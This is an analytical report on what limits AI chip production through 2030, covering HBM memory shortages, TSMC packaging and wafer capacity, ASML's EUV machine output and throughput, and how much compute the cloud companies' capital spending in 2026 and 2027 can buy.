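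Larger packages could slow supply growth because big rectangles waste more of a round wafer's area. TSMC now makes packages with five times the maximum area of a single lithography exposure and is developing versions with nine and fourteen times that area. If the nine-exposure package is square, only five fit on a wafer.

TSMC plans to address this with square panels, in a process called CoPoS. TrendForce (2026) reports a panel size of 310 × 310 mm, which would hold nine of the same packages. It expects pilot production in 2027 and mass production in the second half of 2028, too late to change the figures in the table much.

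### HBM supply and its cost

HBM is stacked DRAM, the same basic kind of memory that phones and PCs use. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Micron estimated the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

Memory is now the largest cost in an AI chip. Epoch AI found that it rose from 52 percent of spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. Allowing for uncertainty in memory costs alone, the ranges are 48 to 56 percent and 60 to 67 percent. They would overlap only if the errors in all the other component costs were in the opposite direction from the error in memory costs, which is unlikely. Total component spending by the four designers grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

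Chips have been gaining memory faster than speed. An H100 has 80 GB of memory per H100e of speed, while a B300 has 114 GB. HBM supply therefore had to grow faster than compute as production shifted from the H100 to the B300. This could reverse if a successor doubled the B300's speed with the same memory, which would lower the requirement to 57 GB per H100e.

SK Hynix's supply outlook has become much tighter in a year. In October 2025, it expected HBM to stay scarce through 2027 (Asia Business Daily, *SK Hynix*, 2025). A year later, it expected the memory shortage to last through 2030 (Nam, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, 2026). Its executives said that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply and that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029 (董, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, 2026).

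Calling SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028 "sold out" is a slight overstatement. Long-term contracts with 14 customers cover just over half of it, and the rest of the claim depends on orders still under negotiation. Buyers also tend to ask for more than they need in a shortage, though the contracts include deposits that discourage this.

The other two suppliers have given less guidance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) described all three suppliers as effectively sold out in May 2026. Samsung seems to be expanding fastest. The research firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung's HBM revenue passed SK Hynix's in the third quarter of 2026 (reported in 권 and 박, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*, 2026).

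New factories will add supply slowly. SK Hynix expects its M15X plant to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, and it plans to increase capital spending substantially in 2027, partly to start up its first fab at Yongin. To avoid overbuilding, it will put up the shells of new fabs early but install equipment only as demand requires. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for production lines.

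### What happens to ordinary memory

HBM competes with ordinary memory for DRAM factory capacity. SK Hynix expects the industry to be able to meet about 25 percent more DRAM demand in 2027 than in 2026. HBM output can grow faster than that only if output of other DRAM grows more slowly.

Suppose HBM takes a fifth of DRAM output in 2026 and then has to grow 2.2x in 2027 to keep up with the packaging plans. Total output would rise from 100 to 125 units and HBM from 20 to 44, leaving 81 units for everything else, up from 80 the year before. Phones, PCs and ordinary servers would get almost no additional memory. In practice they would get even less, because HBM uses more factory capacity per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM.

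Prices already reflect the shortage. SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than four times that of a year earlier, with an operating margin of 80 percent. Output can't have grown nearly that fast, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices. TSMC said in July 2026 that rising component prices were hurting sales of consumer devices. Higher component prices also reduce how much compute a given budget buys.

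### Does packaging still limit production in late 2026?

Packaging is still in short supply. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS packaging capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026 (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that it was still short in September, along with TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm wafers.

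Memory appears to be scarcer than packaging capacity, judging by how chip designers have responded. Some of SK Hynix's customers, reportedly including Nvidia, want to switch from 12-layer memory stacks to 8-layer ones. The same number of memory dies then makes 50 percent more stacks, which can go into more AI chips. The switch would be pointless without packaging capacity for the additional chips. It is the opposite of the move to taller stacks that Dean expected in 2025.

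If each chip had a third less memory, HBM supply would need to grow only about 1.5x in 2027, instead of 2.2x, to keep up with packaging. The reduction will be smaller in practice, because SK Hynix plans to use denser dies in the 8-layer stacks. Totals in H100e would not reflect any reduction in memory, because that unit doesn't measure it.

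## When do wafers and lithography machines become the limit?

If annual additions of AI compute keep growing 2.5x, AI chips will need about 60 percent of the world's most advanced lithography machines in 2028 and more than all of them in 2030. If growth slows to what TSMC's packaging plans allow, AI chips will need a little under 60 percent in 2030, and makers of phones, PCs and servers could still get more capacity than they have now. Wafers from TSMC's 3 nm lines will become scarce sooner and could hold back AI chip production in 2027.

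### Why the constraint moves to chip factories

TSMC expects to ship 11 times as many wafers for AI accelerators in 2026 as in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. That is about 1.8x growth a year. TSMC's combined capacity for its 3 nm and 5 nm processes, two recent generations of chipmaking, grows only about 1.25x a year between 2022 and 2027.

Production of AI silicon could grow faster than factory capacity because AI chips started with a small share of the wafers and took capacity from other products. This gets harder as their share rises. Once their share stops rising, production of AI silicon can grow only as fast as factory capacity.

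Shortages of packaging and power are quicker to fix than shortages of wafers and lithography machines. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said that a data center takes less than a year to build and that Amazon has finished some in eight months. A chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years. He expects lithography machines to become the tightest constraint by 2028 or 2029.

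TSMC's C.C. Wei also says a fab takes two to three years to build, plus another one to two years to reach mass production (Focus Taiwan). He was responding to Elon Musk's plan for a giant fab called TeraFab, and told analysts there were "no shortcuts" (SemiWiki).

After a fab is built, it still has to be equipped and brought up to full output. Making an advanced chip takes about 5,000 steps, and the fab needs working equipment for all of them before it can sell anything. TSMC had finished building its second Arizona fab by October 2026 but did not expect production until the third quarter of 2027. Global Semi Research expects the next 3 nm phase at Tainan, in Taiwan, to receive equipment in early 2027, start production around the middle of the year, and take up to another year to reach its full capacity of 25,000 wafers a month.

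TSMC can move faster at sites it already runs, such as Tainan, where its newest 3 nm project is due to start production in early 2028. But a fab approved today on a new site will probably contribute little before 2030.

### Patel's calculation

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print a chip's finest layers. They fire lasers at droplets of tin to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and mirrors project the pattern from a stencil, called a mask, onto the wafer. The wafer goes through the machine once for each EUV layer, and each trip is called a pass. About 20 of the roughly 70 printed layers on a 3 nm wafer need EUV, and older deep ultraviolet machines print the rest.

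Patel used the number of passes to work out how many gigawatts of AI chips the world's EUV machines could make in 2030:

1. **Wafers:** One gigawatt of data-center capacity filled with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of memory.
2. **Passes:** The 3 nm wafers need 55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million passes. The other wafers, at about five passes each on average, bring the total to roughly 2 million.
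3. **Passes per machine:** A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time makes 75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes a year.
4. **Machines per gigawatt:** 2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4, which Patel rounds up to 3.5.
5. **Machines in 2030:** Chipmakers had 250 to 300 machines in early 2026. ASML, the only manufacturer, would add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 in 2030, for a total of around 700.
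6. **Ceiling:** 700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 GW of AI chips a year.

The 200 GW is a flow, more than six times the stock of about 30 GW at the start of 2026. It is a ceiling because reaching it would require using every lithography machine for AI, which Patel does not expect to happen.

Almost half of the lithography passes are for memory and the small number of 5 nm wafers. Memory makers therefore compete with TSMC for the same machines, and a shift to chips with less memory would raise the limit on AI compute.

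A ceiling in gigawatts is also only an approximate ceiling on compute. If later chips draw more power per unit of silicon, chips made from the same number of wafers will use more gigawatts without providing more computing power.

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle to getting more lithography machines. Patel estimates that 3.5 machines cost about $1.2 billion, and that the gigawatt of data center capacity they make chips for each year costs about $50 billion. AI companies could therefore pay far more for lithography with little effect on the total cost of a data center.

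### How many machines can ASML build?

ASML has raised its plans since Patel's interview. In April 2026, it expected to ship 60 of its standard "low-NA" EUV machines that year, 25 percent more than in 2025, and to have capacity for 80 in 2027 (RTÉ). In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65, planned to add 30 percent for 2027 and was investigating another 30 percent for 2028. Both increases together would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, which is already above Patel's figure for 2030.

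By October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand and that the company was looking for ways to add more than 30 percent in 2028 (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that such interest is not a sale and that customers can still change their forecasts.

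The table shows how much ASML's plans change the limit. Each row starts from 275 machines, the middle of Patel's range, and uses 3.5 machines per gigawatt.

| ASML's output | Machines built, 2026–2030 | Machines at end of 2030 | Ceiling on AI chips in 2030 (GW a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, March 2026: 70 a year, rising to 100 | 430 | 705 | 200 |
| ASML's July plan to 2028, then flat at 110 | 480 | 755 | 215 |
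| ASML's July plan to 2028, then 30 percent growth a year | 590 | 865 | 245 |

Even the fastest expansion raises the ceiling by less than a quarter, because many of the machines in use in 2030 already exist or will arrive by 2028. Machines delivered close to 2030 help even less, because ASML takes each one apart after testing, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months. Counting only machines delivered by the end of 2029 lowers Patel's ceiling to about 170 GW.

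ASML expects to manage the increase in output without new clean rooms (Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026)). The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that ASML is cutting the time to build and test a machine from 22 weeks to 15 or 16. The same floor space could then produce about 40 percent more machines, enough for the 2027 increase but not for the 2028 increase as well. The company also began building a second campus in Eindhoven in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

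ASML's suppliers may find it harder to increase production than ASML. Patel counts more than ten thousand of them, including the German optics company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's machines with a small and very specialised workforce. Patel thinks these companies have been slow to expand because they have lived through booms and busts and do not believe the AI industry's demand forecasts.

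Nobody knows what will happen after 2028, but the flat scenario is close to one outside analyst's forecast. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* models sales growth of 28 percent a year from 2026 to 2028, then high single digits in 2029 and 2030, with little new capacity. In its pessimistic scenario, sales stop growing in those last two years while chipmakers put the machines they have already bought into use.

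### How fast do the machines work?

The ceiling depends more on each machine's throughput than on how many machines ASML makes. Patel assumes 75 wafers an hour and deliberately ignores future improvements. ASML's own figures are about three times as high. *阿斯麥2026Q1業績直播*, an AI-generated summary of the company's first-quarter call from 業績會第一現場, gives 230 wafers an hour for an upgraded NXE:3800E, a current model, and 260 for the F version. At 230 wafers an hour, a gigawatt of AI chips a year would take only 1.1 machines, so 700 machines could make over 600 GW a year.

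The lower number is probably much closer to what the fleet achieves. Many machines are older and slower, and layers that need a stronger exposure take longer than the rated speed suggests. If every machine managed 230 an hour, TSMC could run 180,000 3 nm wafers a month on about 24 of the roughly 300 machines worldwide. Chipmakers would then have little reason to book nearly all of ASML's EUV capacity through 2027, but Euronext's *asml capacity upgrade soothes ai chip bottleneck fears* reports that they have.

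Still, the machines' throughput will very likely improve somewhat by 2030. ASML plans to double the power of the light source from 500 to 1,000 watts, according to Patel, and demand for productivity upgrades pushed its service and upgrade sales to €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the average machine reached 100 wafers an hour, the ceiling would rise by a third, to about 270 GW. That increase is larger than ASML would achieve by growing 30 percent a year to the end of the decade.

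### A base case of 25 GW

The energy data company Enverus forecast in June 2026 that annual production of AI chips would grow from about 1.2 GW in 2023 to 25 GW in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 GW (summarised in Haubert 2026, *The Binding Constraint*). The 200 GW estimate is eight times as high, although both estimates start from EUV machines.

The biggest reason is AI's share of the machines. Enverus estimates that AI used 20 to 25 percent of all EUV passes in 2025 and expects about 30 percent by 2030, because chipmakers have already committed the rest to other products. It expects most of the growth to come from new machines. Thirty percent of Patel's 200 GW is 60 GW.

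Most of the remaining gap probably arises because Enverus seems to count only the chips' rated power, while Patel counts data-center capacity. Dean estimated that the industry made about 2 million H100e in 2023. At 700 watts per bare chip, that comes to 1.4 GW, close to Enverus's 1.2 GW. Including each chip's share of server and network power would bring the total to 2.9 GW.

Chips use about 40 percent of a data center's electricity when cooling is included, and nearly 60 percent of a GB200 server's IT power. At these shares, 60 GW corresponds to 24 to 34 GW of chips. The two sources therefore give roughly similar estimates of what the machines can do, and differ mainly in how many machines they assume will be used for AI.

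The Enverus base case looks too low given projected sales for 2026. If additions keep growing 2.5x a year, sales will reach about 33 million H100e in 2026. At the rated power of Nvidia's B200 and B300, that is 16 to 18 GW of chips, already about the bottom of Enverus's range for 2030. For sales to reach only 25 GW by 2030, growth would have to slow to roughly 10 percent a year.

If Enverus instead meant IT power, its forecast would look worse, because the same 33 million H100e would draw about 27 GW in GB200 servers, more than the base case for 2030. Patel estimates that the United States alone will add about 20 GW of data-center capacity in 2026, which also suggests that production is well ahead of the Enverus path.

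Under ASML's July plan, the number of EUV machines should more than double between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. If AI kept its 2026 share of them, AI chip production would reach about 35 to 40 GW in the unit Enverus appears to use, at or above the top of Enverus's range. The base case requires either that AI's share fall below its 2026 level or that chipmakers use the machines much less.

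### TSMC's wafer plans

EUV machines are useful only inside a finished fab, and most of the fabs that matter for AI belong to TSMC. TSMC built or converted nine fab phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four. According to 张, in October 2026 it planned to build 13 more plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, plus five or six abroad.

TSMC's 3 nm process is the most important for the next generation of AI chips. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) cites a Taiwanese report that output would reach 180,000 wafers a month early in the fourth quarter, two to three months ahead of expectations. Global Semi Research estimates 200,000 for 2026 and expects 250,000 in 2027. The increase would come equally from a new phase and from refitting an older fab.

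The supply of 3 nm wafers may not be enough for 2027. TSMC's packaging plans would allow about 1.7 times as much AI silicon as in 2026, or roughly 46 GW by Patel's measure. If all of it were Rubin-type hardware, it would need 2.5 million 3 nm wafers. Capacity that grows from 200,000 to 250,000 wafers a month would yield about 2.7 million over the year, but phone and server processors also need some of those wafers. AI companies can ease a shortage by continuing to buy chips made on 5 nm-family processes, such as Nvidia's current B300.

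TSMC is converting some 5 nm lines to 3 nm, which is relatively cheap because 3 nm reuses 85 to 90 percent of the equipment. The conversion helps customers who want newer chips, but it adds no EUV machines to the world's total, since the 5 nm lines use EUV too.

Capacity is growing fastest at 2 nm. TSMC expected to approach 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and plans to increase capacity for 2 nm and a close relative, A16, by 70 percent a year through 2028. That would give about 290,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028. Together with 250,000 at 3 nm, this would be enough for almost 120 GW of AI hardware a year if all the wafers went to AI and each gigawatt needed as many as a gigawatt of Rubin hardware does. TSMC also plans to open two more 3 nm fabs in 2028, in Tainan and in Kumamoto, Japan, which would raise the total.

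TSMC's spending suggests that it will keep expanding. It has not given a capital budget for 2027, but analysts forecast $75 billion on average, up from $60 to $64 billion in 2026. Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. TSMC's finance chief acknowledged in October that equipment was in short supply. The company does not plan to adopt high-NA machines, ASML's newer, more precise EUV machines, until 2030, so they will add little to its output this decade.

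### How much can phones and PCs give up?

Patel argues that phone and PC makers have almost no capacity left to give up, because Nvidia is already TSMC's largest customer. TSMC's revenue partly supports this. In the third quarter of 2026, 68 percent came from high-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators and processors for servers and PCs, and 21 percent came from smartphones. If TSMC could convert all of its smartphone business to high-performance computing, the one-time gain for that category would be about 30 percent.

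Revenue is a poor measure of wafers, though, because TSMC earns higher margins on high-performance chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI's share in 2025, measured in logic dies, was only 10 to 12 percent. Enverus's estimate is higher, at 20 to 25 percent of EUV passes, possibly because it includes memory and the other chips in an AI server.

Some of that capacity is hard to shift to AI accelerators. AI data centers also need ordinary processors and network chips, and Patel says TSMC prefers to give wafers to processors over accelerators because it sees demand for processors as steadier. Apple used the vast majority of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2025, and moving its phone chips to 2 nm frees 3 nm wafers for AI. But the 2 nm chips also need EUV machines, so the move does little to relieve an EUV shortage.

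The table below estimates how soon AI's needs would force chipmakers to make less of other products. AI production in 2026 takes about 95 lithography machines (27 GW times 3.5 machines per GW). The third column assumes that annual additions in H100e keep growing 2.5x a year and that chips gain 1.35x a year in speed per unit of silicon, as in Dean's model, so the amount of silicon grows about 1.85x a year. The last column uses TSMC's packaging plans to 2028 and assumes growth of 1.4x a year after that.

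| Year | EUV machines at year-end | Needed for AI at 2.5x growth | Needed for AI under packaging plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 340 | 95 | 95 |
| 2027 | 425 | 175 | 160 |
| 2028 | 535 | 325 | 220 |
| 2029 | 645 | 600 | 310 |
| 2030 | 755 | 1,110 | 435 |

At 2.5x growth, the number of EUV machines left for everything other than AI would fall from 245 in 2026 to 210 in 2028 and 45 in 2029. Production of phones, PCs and ordinary servers can't plausibly shrink that fast, so a shortage of EUV machines would slow AI's growth during 2029 at the latest, which fits Patel's timing.

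Under the packaging plans, 320 EUV machines would remain for other products in 2030, about 30 percent more than in 2026, even as AI's share doubled. Packaging and memory would then be tighter limits than EUV through 2030.

The table treats Patel's gigawatt as IT power. If that gigawatt also includes cooling, AI already uses at least 30 percent of the lithography machines in 2026 and will reach the limit sooner. Faster machines would delay the limit.

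Dean forecast that growth in AI chip production would slow to 1.25x a year after 2027, which now looks somewhat early. That rate is close to the growth in the number of machines, so Dean in effect assumes that AI's share stops rising at about 40 percent.

Europe 2031 used Patel's estimate to check its forecast of about 370 GW of AI compute in 2031. It calculated that the world's EUV machines could produce 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 to 2031, or 390 to 430 GW if half their capacity went to AI. Growing from 30 GW to 370 GW would take about 40 percent of the machines' total capacity over that period. That share is well above what Enverus expects but below what AI would need in 2030 under the packaging plans.

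### Could older fabs help?

Chipmakers could also make AI chips on older processes. Nvidia's A100 was a 7 nm chip, and manufacturers can make 7 nm chips without EUV by exposing each fine layer several times with deep ultraviolet light. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that old 7 nm lines might supply another 50 to 100 GW.

Dylan Patel thinks this could happen if buyers are desperate enough, but doubts it would be worth much. Large models run on many chips at once, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. Spreading a model over more, weaker chips therefore loses more performance than their rated speeds suggest. For example, Patel says Nvidia's Blackwell chips run some large models about 20 times as fast as its older Hopper chips, though their rated speed is only two or three times as high.

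But Blackwell and Hopper come from the same generation of TSMC's process, so that gain is mostly due to better chip design and networking. Patel accepts that a new 7 nm chip could achieve some of the same gain. Electricity would be a bigger drawback, because an A100 needs about 2.7 times as much power per H100e as a B200. Even a much better 7 nm design would make sense only for buyers who had more power than chips to use it.

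## How much compute does announced capital spending buy?

Forecasts of cloud companies' capital spending in 2027 range from about $1.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. At recent ratios of spending to chip sales, that would buy 40 to 65 million H100e of new compute, up from about 33 million in 2026 but less than the 73 million that TSMC's packaging plans allow. Money could become a tighter limit from 2028, because the biggest spenders are already using nearly all the cash their businesses generate.

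### What the companies have announced

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending guidance of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 to $740 billion as of late October.

| Company | 2026 guidance in January | In July | In October | Spent in Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn | $78.7bn |
| Google | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn | $51.4bn |
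| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn | $34.9bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn | $45.2bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–745bn | $720–740bn | $210bn |

These figures cover all capital spending. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter.

The guidance for 2027 does not yet include figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects its capex to "increase significantly". Microsoft expects its spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in total, an increase of about 37 percent.

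Analysts' totals for 2027 are higher, partly because they cover more companies:

- TrendForce forecast in October that nine companies would spend 60 percent more than in 2026, or about $1.53 trillion. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) lists them as Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.
- S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), from August, gives a combined figure for the hyperscalers, probably the six largest, since its cash-flow forecast covers those six.
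- Morgan Stanley expected $1.2 trillion of cloud capex worldwide in a September estimate.
- DIGITIMES's *AI供應鏈2027仍有好光景 電力與監管壓力2028顯現* (2026) reported an expected $1.17 trillion for cloud providers at the end of November.

The lowest and highest totals may be consistent with each other. If spending by the four companies in the table grew at TrendForce's 60 percent rate, it would reach $1.17 trillion, the same as the DIGITIMES figure.

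### From dollars to chips

The compute bought equals total capex times the share that goes to AI, times the share of AI capex spent on servers and networking, divided by the cost of an H100e. The table shows this calculation for 2027 with a low and a high set of inputs.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Total capex | $1.17tn | $1.53tn |
| Share for AI | 75% | 81% |
| Share of AI spending for servers and networking | 65% | 75% |
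| Spending on AI servers and networking | $570bn | $930bn |
| Cost per H100e, with server and network | $27,500 | $17,400 |
| Compute bought in 2027 | 21 million H100e | 53 million H100e |
| Part of it running by the end of 2027 | 9 million H100e | 45 million H100e |

The AI shares are TrendForce's figures for AI servers' share of server sales by value, which is only a proxy for AI's share of capex. 金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026) gives nearly 75 percent for 2026 and about 81 percent for 2027. IEEE ComSoc's *Dell'Oro* (2026) puts AI's share of hyperscaler capex itself at 75 percent, but that figure appears in a machine-generated table.

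The low share for servers and networking is the one Google reported for its technical infrastructure in the third quarter. The high share is the portion of Microsoft's capex that went to short-lived assets, mainly processors and GPUs.

The low case uses a cost of $27,500 per H100e. This follows from Patel's estimate of about $50 billion per gigawatt, assuming two-thirds goes to IT equipment, as in Van Nieuwerburgh's split, since a gigawatt of GB200 servers provides 1.21 million H100e. The result is pessimistic because Patel's price is for newer Rubin hardware, which should be faster than GB200. The high case starts from Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion per gigawatt, which gives $22,600 per H100e by the same method, and lowers that cost to reflect one year of improvement in cost-effectiveness at Epoch AI's rate of 30 percent per year.

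The last row uses Epoch AI's range for the delay between sale and operation, which is half a quarter to two quarters. The delay matters because spending rises during the year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft will spend about 58 percent of their 2026 total in the second half. If 2027 follows the same pattern, a two-quarter delay would leave 42 percent of the chips bought that year running by the end of December. Chips bought in late 2026 would also start up during 2027, so the operating stock would grow by more than the figure in the last row.

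Dividing AI capex by Patel's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt gives 18 to 25 GW for 2027, about half of the 46 GW that TSMC's packaging plans would support. Microsoft's spending suggests that the price is about right. Microsoft (2026) reported $41 billion of capex for the quarter to June 2026, in which it added about a gigawatt of capacity. This check is loose because some of that gigawatt was for ordinary computing and some of the money was for later capacity.

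### Does the conversion work for past years?

TrendForce's growth rate implies that the nine companies spent about $465 billion in 2025. The method assumes that 75 percent of spending goes to AI, that two-thirds of that goes to servers and networking, and that each H100e costs $22,600. It gives about 10 million H100e for 2025 and 21 million for 2026. Epoch AI's count for 2025 was about 13 million, and sales in 2026 are on course for about 33 million. The method's estimates are therefore about a fifth too low for 2025 and a third too low for 2026.

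Chip purchases by governments and other companies, including CoreWeave and Tesla, explain some of the shortfall. Google also gets more compute for its money because it doesn't pay Nvidia's margin on its TPUs.

The 33 million figure may also be too high, because it is an extrapolation and the evidence from sales is mixed. TrendForce expects AI servers worth $479 billion in 2026. Spread over 33 million H100e, that is $14,500 each for a complete server, slightly less than the price of a bare B200. Gartner (2026) forecast $1.6 trillion of chip revenue for the year, with 36.5 percent, or $584 billion, from AI data centers. That is $17,700 per H100e, close to the price of a B300, but it probably includes ordinary processors, memory and network chips. A server should cost more than the chips inside it, so the two firms must be counting different things.

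A cruder ratio avoids most of these problems. Dividing the nine companies' total capex by all the AI compute sold gives about $36,000 per H100e in 2025 and $29,000 in 2026. This ratio accounts for other buyers and cheap TPUs, as long as their market shares don't change much. If it stays at $29,000, capex of $1.17 to $1.53 trillion in 2027 implies sales of 40 to 53 million H100e that year. If it falls by another fifth, the range is 50 to 65 million.

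Epoch AI's shortcut multiplies yearly growth in capex (1.7) by the gain in cost-effectiveness (1.3), which gives 2.2-fold growth in additions of compute. With TrendForce's capex growth rates, the factor is 2.7 for 2026 and 2.1 for 2027. A 2.1-fold increase from 33 million H100e would be almost 70 million, a little above the range from the cruder ratio. All these factors depend on chips continuing to get cheaper, which is in doubt for 2027.

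### Higher prices

TrendForce raised its forecast for spending growth in 2027 from 50 to 60 percent for three reasons that don't involve buying more chips: servers had become more expensive, shortages were raising component prices, and some suppliers wanted payment in advance. In August, TrendForce expected the nine companies to spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). By October it had raised that total by more than $200 billion, while its forecast for growth in AI server shipments in 2026 had risen only from 31 to 32.2 percent.

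TrendForce expects the value of AI servers to grow by about 92 percent in 2027 and the number shipped by about 36 percent, which would make the average server 41 percent more expensive. Buyers will also be getting faster machines. Dean expected a Rubin GPU to match six H100s, compared with 2.53 for a B300, so a server could cost 41 percent more and still be cheaper per H100e. If the higher price brought no extra performance, the industry would add only about 45 million H100e.

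Microsoft is one of the few companies with a published figure for how much rising prices add to its spending. In May, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) reported that roughly $25 billion of Microsoft's $190 billion capital spending outlook for 2026 came from rising component prices. About 13 percent of the budget therefore covers higher prices rather than additional hardware.

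Memory, already the largest cost in an AI chip, is the main cause. TrendForce estimated in August that contract prices for high-bandwidth memory could rise by 70 to 140 percent in 2027. Chip designers spent roughly $30 billion on this memory in 2025, or about $2,400 for each H100e sold. An increase of that size from the 2025 level would add $1,700 to $3,300 to a server cost of $22,600 per H100e, or 7 to 15 percent. Buyers would pay more than that if Nvidia kept its percentage margin, and ordinary server memory is getting more expensive too.

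TrendForce also expected memory to take 68 percent of cloud capex in 2027, which is hard to believe. Even on the August total, that would be about $880 billion, nearly 80 percent of the value of all the servers it expects the world to buy. Little would be left for processors and Nvidia's profits. Morgan Stanley estimates that memory will take more than half, which is still a lot for companies that spend a quarter to a third of their capex on buildings and other long-lived assets.

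There are some signs that inflation will be milder. Dell's AI server revenue doubled in the year to the quarter that ended in July 2026, and EconoTimes attributes this mainly to higher unit sales. In November, TrendForce cut its forecast for 2027 memory revenue after Chinese cloud companies reduced their orders, according to TechPowerUp's *Cuts to Chinese CSP Demand Expecting to Slow Memory Industry Revenue Growth*. Other cloud companies quickly took up the DRAM, so it will stay scarce. But TrendForce now expects DRAM price increases to shrink each quarter and stop in the second half of 2027, as IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reports.

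### Leases and spending for later years

Capex totals can count leased chips twice or omit them. When Microsoft rents GPUs from a smaller cloud company, that company records its purchase of the GPUs as capex. If the contract is a finance lease, which accountants treat much like a purchase, Microsoft also records capex, so a total that includes both companies counts the same chips twice. If the contract is an operating lease, which is more like ordinary rent, Microsoft records no capex, so a total that leaves out the smaller company omits the chips.

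Accounting changes can look like changes in investment. In July 2026, Microsoft extended the assumed life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years, which turned more of its future leases into operating leases. This lowered its capital spending outlook for the year to about $175 billion, though its investment plans were otherwise unchanged. In October, Microsoft cut the outlook again to $170 billion, this time because capacity from outside suppliers was arriving late.

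Meta's newest projects may barely appear in its capex for now. It owns 20 percent of data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion in total, and it will start paying to lease them in 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald was unsure whether even Meta's 20 percent share would appear in its reported capex.

Some of this year's spending also pays for compute that will arrive later. Companies make advance payments to suppliers, and they pay for much of a data hall before installing any chips. Google's purchase commitments extend much further ahead. At the end of September they totaled $924 billion, more than four times its planned capex for 2026, though they include energy and inventory as well as equipment.

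The balance between buildings and chips can change quickly. Microsoft's capex was only 30 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but the share for short-lived assets had risen from half to about three-quarters, according to its October results. So its spending on those assets almost doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion. A forecast based on total capex would have missed most of that increase. Microsoft can't repeat this shift, because the share has little room left to rise.

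### Can the companies find the money?

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capital spending. The combined figure for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, it was negative at all of them except Microsoft.

Adding capex back gives a rough estimate of the cash their operations generate. The four spent around $640 billion on capex over those twelve months, so their operations generated about $700 billion. Finance leases make this estimate slightly too high, since the companies don't pay the full cost up front. Capex was already taking about 90 percent of operating cash flow.

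If the companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, they will need up to $300 billion from outside financing or savings. If their operating cash flow grows 30 percent, about the rate Microsoft reported for the latest quarter, that shortfall shrinks to around $100 billion. If capex grows 60 percent, as TrendForce projects, the shortfall would be roughly $260 to $470 billion. None of these figures includes dividends or share buybacks.

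The companies can probably raise that much for a year or two. S&P Global Ratings expects the six largest hyperscalers to have negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, and finds that debt, leases and guarantees are becoming more important. Microsoft is in a better position than most, as it expects its free cash flow to stay positive through June 2027 and had not borrowed for the buildout as of October. Nearly 90 percent of its cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than frontier AI developers, so it depends less on whether those developers can pay their bills. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company could fund its plan and that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028.

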